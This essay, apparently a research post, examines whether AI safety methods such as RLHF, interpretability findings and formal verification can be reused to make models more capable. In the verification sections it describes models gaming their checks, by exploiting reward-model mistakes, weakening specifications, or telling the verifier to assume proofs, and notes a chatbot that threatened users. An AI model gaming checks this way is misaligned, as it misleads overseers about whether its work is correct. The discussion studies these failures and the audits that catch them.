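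The second premise does not hold for knowledge that concerns only a particular hazard. For example, a list of the ingredients that a chemistry assistant should never help anyone buy does not help a developer make the assistant better at chemistry. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, predicts little benefit to capability from making models worse at noticing that they are being tested, but says that making them less inclined to exploit flaws in their scoring could also make AI research assistants easier to use for ordinary work. The inclination to exploit those flaws causes both unsafe behaviour and poor work, so knowing how to fix it can help with both safety and capability.

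The post argues that such overlaps are common. Poor judgement of evidence, muddled conceptual reasoning and unreliability on questions without checkable answers hold back research on both alignment and capability. The post also points out that asking models to "think step by step" looked like a modest way to get more careful answers, but worked on many kinds of task and inspired new training methods.

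A commenter who works on making models better at philosophy thinks this overstates the overlap. Capability researchers often tell the commenter that proposed philosophical training examples are too remote from everyday tasks to help much with them. The commenter sees step-by-step reasoning and training models to follow instructions as among a few exceptions. This evidence is second-hand, and the commenter says they are not an expert on the point. A controlled comparison could test the claim by training a model on philosophy and measuring its performance at programming.

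### The best of a smaller set

The argument for inertness starts from a simple fact about sets. Suppose that a system can choose from a set of actions *A*, and a safety technique limits it to a smaller set *B* contained in *A*. If *u*(*x*) is how well action *x* performs the task, then

max of *u* over *B* ≤ max of *u* over *A*

because the best action in *B* was already available in *A*. A pure restriction, which removes options and adds none, can therefore never improve a system that always finds its best option. Such a system either loses capability or stays the same, and a builder who learns about the restriction gains no action that he didn't already have.

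Actual systems don't always find their best option. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for a task and only ten work. A system picks a plan at random 20 times, with repeats allowed, and uses any plan that works. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Now suppose a safety rule forbids 900 of the plans, all of them useless. Ten of the remaining 100 plans work, so the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The rule makes the system much more capable even though it only removes options.

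The rule helped because it removed the right options. If it had forbidden nine of the ten working plans and 891 of the 990 useless ones, one plan in 100 would still work, and the chance of success would have stayed at 18%. If it had forbidden all ten working plans, the chance would have been zero. A restriction acts like a checker that rejects options before the system tries them, and it helps a limited search only if it keeps a larger share of the working plans than of the useless ones. A rule against deleting a user's files might do this for an error-prone programming assistant, but a rule against discussing chemical weapons would probably not change how well the assistant programs.

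The benefit also shrinks as the system searches more. With 500 tries instead of 20, the unrestricted system would succeed about 99% of the time, so the helpful rule could add almost nothing. A restriction that improves today's models may therefore do nothing for later models that search more thoroughly, or make them worse.

Even limiting the amount of search can be helpful. Stroebl and colleagues had language models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then used a larger set to check whether it really worked. A working program earned one point, and a faulty one lost between zero and eight. When faulty programs were penalized, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even when computation was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and the programs that eventually pass are more often faulty. If a model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts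 and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the builder does better to submit nothing.

But nobody needs to impose this limit on the builder. Once he knows that extra attempts do more harm than good, he can choose to stop, just as he can tell his system to avoid the 900 useless plans. Knowing which options to avoid can be valuable to him even when the power to enforce the restriction is not.

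### A conjecture about methods and targets

In each of these arguments, an unrestricted builder could use the procedure more easily than its target. A tool for studying how a network represents nerve gas, for example, might also show how it represents algebra. The best replies all concern the target, such as a disposition that ordinary tasks don't call on, a verdict unrelated to correctness, knowledge of a single hazard, or a ban that removes good and bad plans alike. This suggests the conjecture that the methods of safety techniques can usually be reused to raise capability, but their targets often can't.

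The commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes nearly the same distinction, granting that techniques "generalize by default" but arguing that a set of training examples need not. The commenter imagines one of the few living speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, who wants language models to speak it. That person could make models much better at Ainu without making them better at debating ethics in English, even though debates in the two languages require mostly the same skills. The post focuses on the method and suggests that other people could adapt any technique for drawing out philosophical skill to other kinds of reasoning.

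A reader commenting on *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives an example of how little work it can take to change a technique's target. A system that predicts the results of an action before taking it can use the same procedure to check whether the action would be ethical, whether it would work, or what it would cost. Adding the ethical check makes each decision slightly slower, but the checks share almost all of their design work.

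If the conjecture is right, the technique most likely to be inert is one that applies a method capability researchers already have to a target that ordinary tasks never involve. A new method would be a worse candidate, even if its inventors had aimed it at something as narrow as one virus. Evidence against the conjecture would be several safety methods that stop working when applied to ordinary tasks, or several narrow safety targets, such as lists of hazardous facts, that builders could use to improve models at mathematics or programming.

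## What happened with human feedback and interpretability?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and interpretability have been studied long enough to test this conjecture. Researchers pursued both partly to make AI safer, and developers building stronger systems later used both. RLHF gave them a method for training chatbots, and interpretability gave them findings about how language models work.

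### How RLHF works

The first experiments, in 2017, trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Paul Christiano, who worked on them at OpenAI, wanted a basic method in place before researchers tackled the harder problem of supervising systems whose actions people cannot easily judge. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web text, into InstructGPT.

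The researchers first had about 40 contractors write good answers to users' requests, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This step is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples.

Next came comparisons. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which gave between six and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The researchers used these pairs to train the reward model, which gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For a better answer *w* and a worse answer *l*, the training minimises the average of

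−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *w*) − *r*(*x*, *l*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The *σ* term is the probability the reward model gives to the contractor's choice. If the model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the other, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

In the last step, the language model wrote its own answers and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase the average of

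*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and *π*₀ is the probability from the model produced by the demonstration step, where training started. The second term penalises the model for moving far from that starting point, because an unusual answer may score well only by exploiting a mistake in the reward model. The constant *β* sets the size of the penalty.

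Nothing in these formulas concerns safety. The target comes from the contractors' rankings, and even those leaned towards usefulness. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, though they told contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

### What RLHF did for capability

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

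RLHF at first lowered the model's scores on standard academic tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. A researcher who looked only at those tests would have concluded that RLHF made the model worse, even though it gave the company's customers better answers to their actual requests.

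Some of the improvement came from making existing abilities easier to use. GPT-3 could already answer questions about code, for example, but needed more careful prompting, so a skilled user would have gained less from RLHF than a casual one. The improvement still counts as capability in the sense used here, because the tuned model was better at ordinary tasks such as writing, brainstorming and answering questions.

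InstructGPT's improvement at following instructions also extended to harmful ones. When researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did.

In 2026, *What Broke & Why* still assigned open-ended helpfulness to RLHF, but it assigned mathematics and code to verifiable rewards. Even with verifiable rewards, *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective and changed only the source of the reward.

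### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In early 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments.

Christiano argued that RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success. He credited the conversational format, the easy access and the public's surprise at how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and he expected other people to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially. Overall, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

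Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. He argued that good dialogues for supervised training would have been much harder to produce, especially ones that stopped a chatbot from saying offensive things. He also doubted that others would have developed the method as soon. Anthropic was the only other company he knew of that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and it employed many of the same people.

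The two men also estimated how much later AGI would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks and Habryka said eight to 16. Christiano was willing to accept Habryka's view that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment of $200–500 billion. Christiano estimated that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted a single year.

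Habryka believed that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. He reached his higher figure by also allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had set off a far more consequential race between companies.

Both estimates are of ChatGPT's effect, and RLHF accounts for only a fraction of it. Habryka put that fraction at a half or more, so his estimate implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. Christiano gave no fraction, but if it were a tenth, his estimate would imply less than three days. The largest disagreement is therefore over how well OpenAI could have done without RLHF.

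Ouyang and colleagues had already reported that contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. This counts against the idea that supervised training was just as good, but it isn't conclusive. A preference rate measures how often one answer is better, not by how much, and the researchers didn't test whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have closed the gap. Christiano had seen comparisons of two later OpenAI models, one tuned by supervised learning and the other by RLHF, that suggested a real but modest difference.

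Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not commercially viable. Another commenter noted that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. The chatbot also searched the web, so hostile users could plant text for it to find.

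A better experiment would train two chatbots from the same base model with the same contractor budget, one with demonstration dialogues alone and the other with demonstrations followed by RLHF. Researchers would randomly assign users to the chatbots and record how many came back. They would also count rare, embarrassing failures, because a company may cancel a product over a few terrible answers even if the average answer is good. If the chatbot trained only on demonstrations kept as many users and failed no more often, Christiano would be right about ChatGPT.

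That experiment could not show when competitors would have developed RLHF on their own. Dated internal records from companies without ties to OpenAI's safety researchers would help, particularly if they showed plans for RLHF that predate ChatGPT's release. The effect of investment on when AGI arrives is even harder to measure, and both men were guessing.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much RLHF affected timelines, but neither denied that it makes models more useful. Their dispute therefore matters less for the question of repurposing, since developers in 2022 could use RLHF to improve their models.

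### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability has contributed to capability less directly. Its best-documented contribution began with a finding about Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and its attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

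In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied parts of these layers called induction heads. If a name such as "Ada Okafor" has appeared in a text and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and predicts that "Okafor" will follow. The researchers argued that induction heads might account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

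Other researchers were looking for a cheaper replacement for attention. One candidate, the state-space model, keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each step *t* it updates the summary *h* with the new input *x* and produces an output *y*:

*h*ₜ = *Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *Ch*ₜ

These models do the same amount of work per token however long the text is, but they were worse than Transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to look for the reason, citing Olsson's work as the basis for the tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears twice in a string of symbols, and the model must give the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must then give the number that goes with "a".

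The existing state-space models did poorly, so Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember a token after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part holds the most recent tokens, another carries information across the whole text, and multiplying their signals lets the layer compare tokens. They also trained small language models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

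| Type of layer | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state-space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

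The 2025 survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap between state-space layers and attention in language modelling.

Two months after H3, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalised its design in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They based their test tasks on recent work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, and used them to identify the properties of attention that a replacement would need. Their design, Hyena, matched a Transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation.

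*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) also built on H3. In earlier state-space models, *A* and *B* were the same for every token, so the model could not keep some tokens and discard others based on their content. Mamba makes the update depend on the current token. Gu and Dao explain this choice using the induction head task and a task in which a model must copy some tokens and ignore the rest. Their model with about three billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size.

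### Was the idea available elsewhere?

Sceptics replied that interpretability deserved little credit for these designs, since researchers had long used toy tasks to find what networks could not do. The record partly supports them. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, six years before the work on induction heads. Their idea of multiplying signals came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires. Mamba's copying task also adapts an older one.

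But on the older task, associative recall, the problem might have looked small. The earlier state-space models scored 78% and 86% on it, but only 7% and 36% on the induction head task. Olsson and colleagues had also given people a reason to think the induction head task mattered for real language. I would not conclude from this that H3 depended on interpretability, but the work on induction heads probably made the problem easier to see.

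The sceptics also replied that leading models did not use such designs and probably never would. This was a reasonable prediction in 2023, because researchers had proposed many replacements for attention and few had worked well at scale. One interpretability researcher who had made this argument admitted after reading *Mamba* that the argument had become substantially weaker.

That was no longer true by 2026. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) added the delta rule to Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, so that a layer could correct an old entry in its memory instead of only adding a new one. Zhang and colleagues refined that design into Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear* (2025). They combined it with some full attention layers and reported that the mixture outperformed full attention alone on both short and long texts under matched conditions.

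The Chinese company Moonshot, which releases its models under the brand Kimi, then built the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on this mechanism (Kimi, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use full attention. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models.

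Other models are hybrids like Kimi K3. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines several families of them, with up to 397 billion parameters. One family, Qwen3.5, follows every three layers of the *Gated Delta Networks* type with one of full attention. Another, Nemotron-H, uses Mamba-2. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes a variant in which the remaining attention layers use only a recent window of text, which keeps memory use constant.

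We can't tell from this family history how much the work on induction heads contributed to capability. Kimi says that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but credits several changes in architecture together with better data and training. Hybrid models also make the contribution harder to estimate. Raschka explains in *hybrid attention* that their full attention layers give a model periodic access to individual earlier tokens, which older state-space models lacked.

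In Fu and colleagues' experiments, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points of perplexity when neither model had attention layers, but by only 0.2 when each had two. These were small models, and the later designs differ a good deal from H3, but the comparison suggests that a builder who added some attention layers could have gotten much of the benefit without the lesson from induction heads.

### Should interpretability researchers publish?

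H3 and Hyena prompted a debate among interpretability researchers in 2023 about publishing their findings. Those who favoured caution pointed out that nobody can take back a published idea and that most readers of machine learning papers want to improve capability. They also expected a few findings to do most of the good and most of the harm, so a run of harmless papers would be weak evidence that the next major one would be harmless. Some proposed sharing risky findings with a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely.

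Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that secrecy would do more damage than publishing. He wanted a large field that included academics, who need to publish, and he considered interpretability far from being dangerous. He also thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish, since a project whose results would be harmful to share is probably the wrong project. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, similarly suggested avoiding work that is too risky to publish. He added that many techniques that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse.

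The history of induction heads weakens the case for screening papers. Olsson and colleagues were explaining a mechanism in existing models, so a reviewer checking for ways to build better models might well have approved their paper. The reviewer would have needed to know the weaknesses of state-space models to see how the paper could help increase capability. Keeping the paper private might also have achieved little, because associative recall was already public.

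One commenter suggested choosing narrower research subjects. The commenter argued that Anthropic was bound to find things useful for capability because it had tried to understand Transformers in general, whereas research into a model's values would more often help with alignment alone. Defenders of broad research answered that it can reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. The commenter's suggestion fits the conjecture about methods and targets, because the ability to learn from a prompt is useful for almost every ordinary task.

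RLHF fits the conjecture too, but its effect on capability is much easier to establish than that of interpretability. Developers reused the RLHF procedure itself, so anyone with a base model and enough money can train it with and without RLHF and compare the results. Interpretability has mostly given developers ideas, apart from uses such as rewarding a model according to probes of its internal activity, and nobody can test whether researchers who had never heard of induction heads would still have designed H3.

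## Can checking outputs by formal proof be kept from training stronger systems?

Developers could reuse human feedback to increase capability because it gave them a reward, though a model in training could exploit the reward model's mistakes. A check by formal proof is much harder to fool. A verifier is a program that checks whether an output or proof meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what the output must and must not do. Some safety researchers want powerful AI systems to release only outputs that pass such a check. Developers could use the same check to decide which of a model's attempts to reward.

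### How a verifier checks a program

Suppose someone needs a program that finds the first place where a number *x* appears in a list. It should return the position *i*, counting from zero, or the length of the list if *x* isn't there. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, specify this program with three clauses:

1. *i* is at least 0 and at most the length of the list.
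2. If *i* is less than the length of the list, the item at position *i* is *x*.
3. No item before position *i* is *x*.

Only the right answer satisfies all three clauses. A program that always returned the length of the list would satisfy only clauses 1 and 2, and one that always returned 0 would satisfy only clauses 1 and 3.

The obvious program looks at each item in turn and stops when it finds *x* or reaches the end. Testing could show that it works on a few hundred lists, but a verifier has to cover every possible list. The verifier turns the program and the specification into logical statements, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. For this program, the obligations include that it never reads past the end of the list, that it always stops, and that all three clauses of the specification hold when it stops.

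A loop can run any number of times, so the programmer usually has to give the solver an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Here, one invariant is that no item before position *i* is *x*. It holds at the start because there are no earlier items. The program moves on only when the current item is not *x*, so the invariant still holds after each move. If the program reaches the end, the invariant shows that *x* is not in the list.

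Writing these hints, called proof annotations, is the main bottleneck in practice. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that the proofs in published projects are often three to ten times as long as the code.

### Releasing only what has a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of check from programs to AI systems that affect the physical world. The proposal combines a verifier with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs would change its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which changes are acceptable. Before any output can affect anything, the verifier has to prove that the output meets the specification if the world model is right. Where no such proof is possible, the verifier may instead establish an upper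 limit on the probability of a violation.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and its specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. The system would approve a sequence only after showing that the risk of harmful use was below a conservative limit.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so he thinks that proving a DNA sequence safe for people is far beyond present science. He also considers the weights of even small language models too large and complicated to verify. This second objection is weaker against Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, because their verifier can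 check an output without analysing the network that produced it.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety is hard to specify. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, and whether advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person who follows it. A simpler measure might match people's judgement of harm in ordinary cases, but a capable system could exploit the measure's flaws.

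Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are much easier to write. People can already specify a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers can also specify that a self-driving car must not hit anyone, even if they can't define what it means for its cameras to recognise a pedestrian correctly. For harder cases, AI systems could suggest specifications and look for situations in which two candidates disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, and that their approach at least lets outsiders inspect that statement.

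They also answer the objection about world models with a calculation. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* at 0.1%, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The guarantee can therefore allow for an imperfect model, but a system that acts for a long time needs a very accurate one.

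These replies are convincing for narrow tasks, particularly in software, where the program is a mathematical object and the world model can be simple. They don't show that anyone could write an adequate specification for a general assistant. But narrow tasks matter most for the question of repurposing, because researchers can already train models on them with verifiers.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such training because producing proofs takes so much expert labour that they want AI to do most of it. In their plan, one model would translate mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements and another would try to prove them, with reinforcement learning improving both. They would limit the danger by teaching the prover nothing beyond these subjects. A developer who ignored this limit could run the same training on a model with broader knowledge.

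### Using the verifier as a reward

Developers of mathematical systems have trained models this way for several years. Tan describes how DeepSeek-Prover was trained using results from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and credits the same mechanism for AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. It solved 97.1% of the problems in MiniF2F, a test based on competition mathematics, with at most 72 attempts per problem.

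Computer programs are harder, because the model often has to write both the program and its proof. Early in training, nearly every attempt may fail. If the reward depends only on whether the whole program passes, a nearly finished proof then earns the same as a program that doesn't run. Ma and colleagues solved this problem by giving partial credit for each kind of proof obligation. If a task requires *N* obligations of a certain kind and the attempt fails *e* of them, its score for that kind is

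*r* = max(0, *N* − *e*) / *N*

The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores. When the model has to write the code, the score for clauses that must hold at the end has a weight of 1, and the score for safety conditions, such as staying within a list's bounds, has a weight of 0.5. If a task has three final clauses and two safety conditions, and an attempt fails only one final clause, then Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. The researchers fix the number of obligations before the attempt, so a model cannot improve its score by adding trivially true claims.

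A model can also cheat by changing what it has to prove. In the list example, it could delete clause 2 and return 0 every time. It could also insert an instruction telling the verifier to assume that all three clauses hold. Ma and colleagues therefore added an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original and searches the proof for such assumptions. The audit can override the verifier:

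| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Obligations assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

The researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters on DafnyBench, a collection of programs with specifications in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. They removed the code and the proof from each program and asked the model to write both. The model had up to 20 turns to read the verifier's error reports and revise its work. On programs not used in training, the share that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the share rose only to 71.0%.

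The trained model also improved on Rust programs, from 17.2% to 36.6%, even though neither Rust nor its verifier had appeared in training. Anyone building a system to write correct software would value these gains. Their size would depend on the starting model, since the commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% on the same DafnyBench tasks.

A developer who wanted only safety would also have reason to train the model against the verifier. If they released only verified programs, they would have to withhold about a third of the original model's answers but less than 7% of the trained model's, because the training makes the model more capable.

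### A guard against cheating that helps the builder

A builder needs the audit as much as a safety researcher does, even though its only purpose is to stop a model from deceiving its checker. Without the audit, the easiest way for a model to earn a high reward might be to weaken every specification, and the model would learn little about programming. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes a similar guard, which checks that the theorem a model has proved is the one it was given.

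Ma and colleagues don't remove the audit in any of their main comparisons, so we don't know how much of the improvement depends on it. Tan's experiments suggest what can go wrong. He rewarded models for writing Dafny programs that passed the verifier, and their average verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models revise their work over several turns, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

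The audit in Ma and colleagues' system would not have caught this, because the specifications were already too weak and Tan's models didn't need to change them. The remedy was to find specifications without such gaps, which is also the central difficulty in the safety proposal. Tan's supervisor, Max Tegmark, co-wrote that proposal with Dalrymple and others. Better ways of finding gaps in specifications would make a safety guarantee more meaningful and also give developers a cleaner training reward.

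### Fixing real software

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model trained with a verifier could fix faults in well-known Python projects. For each reported fault, the model had to submit a patch and a separate verified program that captured the behaviour the patch should produce. The share of faults it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

This result is weaker evidence about verification than the DafnyBench result. The verifier checked only the separate program. The patch's part of the reward came from each project's hidden tests, so training on those tests could have improved the patches without any proofs.

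The result also depended on a second model, which Ma and colleagues trained to add missing annotations to correct programs. Without the second model, the share of faults the main model resolved went from 62.4% to 68.8%, but the trend over training was indistinguishable from zero. To find out whether writing proofs helps a model repair software, researchers would need to compare this training with the same amount of training on patches alone.

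### Does the training improve ordinary reasoning?

A model that writes better proofs may or may not be better at anything else. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, tried to use formal checks to improve reasoning in general. In one of their examples, Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie lower than Alice, and Diana higher than Charlie. A language model concluded that Diana had scored higher than Bob, which doesn't follow. When Cao and colleagues translated models' reasoning into formal logic, a solver disproved 39.3% of the steps even in solutions that ended with the right answer.

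They had stronger models write solutions that alternated between ordinary prose and short pieces of code for checking the logic. They ran the code, corrected small mismatches and discarded solutions with larger ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models with seven and 14 billion parameters to imitate these solutions, then used reinforcement learning to improve them further. The table gives average scores for the seven-billion-parameter model and its rivals on six tests of logic, mathematics and general reasoning:

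| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 30.0 |
| Same problems, reasoning in prose only | 37.0 |
| RLPR, the best rival that reasons only in prose | 47.0 |
| SimpleTIR, a rival that runs Python code | 49.4 |
| Imitation of checked solutions | 49.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 51.9 |

At 14 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues' model averaged 58.6, against 51.3 for the best rival. They report improvements of 10.4% and 14.2% over rivals that reason in prose, which are relative gains equal to 4.9 and 7.3 points. However, SimpleTIR scored about twice as high as their model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

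The comparison with prose reasoning on the same problems strongly suggests that formal checks can help developers build stronger systems, but it doesn't show that a verifier's output is a good reward for general reasoning. Nearly all of the improvement over the base model came from imitation, and the later reward depended on the final answer and the format, not on whether the proof was valid. The trained model could also run its checks during testing, so some of the gain may come from having the tool.

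Cao and colleagues also found that too much checking was harmful. Their first version required an explicit verdict after every part of a solution, and models began asking the solver to confirm sums instead of working them out. Making the checks optional substantially improved the mathematics scores. An unrestricted builder can also keep the solver without requiring a check at every step.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, rewarded individual reasoning steps. For each step, a solver looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the step is valid and earns a higher reward. This method improved the accuracy of four models' final answers on three benchmarks. All three test formal logic, so the results don't show whether the improvement would extend to programming or science.

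*LongCat-Flash-Prover* can't settle this either. Its informal reasoning stayed about as good as a related general model's, but the team had mixed general material into the training to preserve it.

In *ArgGYM*, a closer test of transfer, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on formal puzzles about conclusions that new evidence can overturn. A typical puzzle contains rules, exceptions and priorities, and the model must work out which claims survive or what additions would defeat one of them. A symbolic program computes the right result and supplies the reward. Like Dafny's verifier, it gives exact verdicts according to formal rules, though it doesn't verify programs.

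Success on new puzzles rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, while scores on general tests changed much less:

| Test | Before | After | Change when neither version's answer was cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.7 | 96.2 | |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 98.0 | 98.6 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 79.7 | 80.2 | |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.4 | 79.8 | +1.9 |
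| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.2 | 78.5 | +2.1 |
| BBEH (varied reasoning) | 48.3 | 50.9 | +1.1 |

On the first three tests, the gain was at most 0.6 points, though on two of them the model already scored above 95% and had little room to improve. The larger gains on the other tests came mostly from answers that no longer ran into the length limit. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the share of answers cut off fell from 6.6% to 1.5%. A model that reaches its answer sooner is cheaper to run, which a builder would value, but raising the limit might have produced much of the same gain in score. Among answers that both versions finished, the gains on GPQA Diamond and BBEH were small enough to be chance.

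Cao and colleagues may have found much larger gains because they started from an older, weaker model, gave it solutions from stronger models and let it use a solver during the tests. Deveci and colleagues started from a model that was already good at mathematics and trained it on one narrow family of puzzles. Leading developers today are closer to Deveci and colleagues' starting point, so I expect training on exact verdicts in a narrow subject to give them modest general gains. But *ArgGYM* covers a single training run of one small model, and training on a broader range of formal problems might transfer better.

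### Which parts could a builder reuse?

The verifier can be reused to train stronger systems. It checks proofs the same way whether the specification concerns a safety limit or a sorting algorithm, and because it rarely makes mistakes, it is an unusually good source of reward. Skill at writing proofs is also reusable because it applies to both kinds of specification.

The world model is partly reusable, because a system that can predict the effects of its actions can plan better, whatever its goals. But a world model made for safety may be deliberately vague. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it could describe a person by a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. That can be enough to prove that no behaviour in the set leads to harm, but it does little to help a planner choose actions that will probably work.

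An unrestricted builder gains nothing from the rule that only outputs proved safe may leave the system, and would lose useful outputs by following it. A verifier rejects good outputs when nobody can prove them safe. A cautious specification for DNA synthesis might also block some useful gene therapies, because they rely on proteins that enter human cells much as a virus does.

This leaves the safety specification. Many of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include goals that any builder would share. A household robot, for instance, must clean rooms as well as avoid hurting people, and a medical system must make precise diagnoses. A builder could use a formal version of either goal as a reward.

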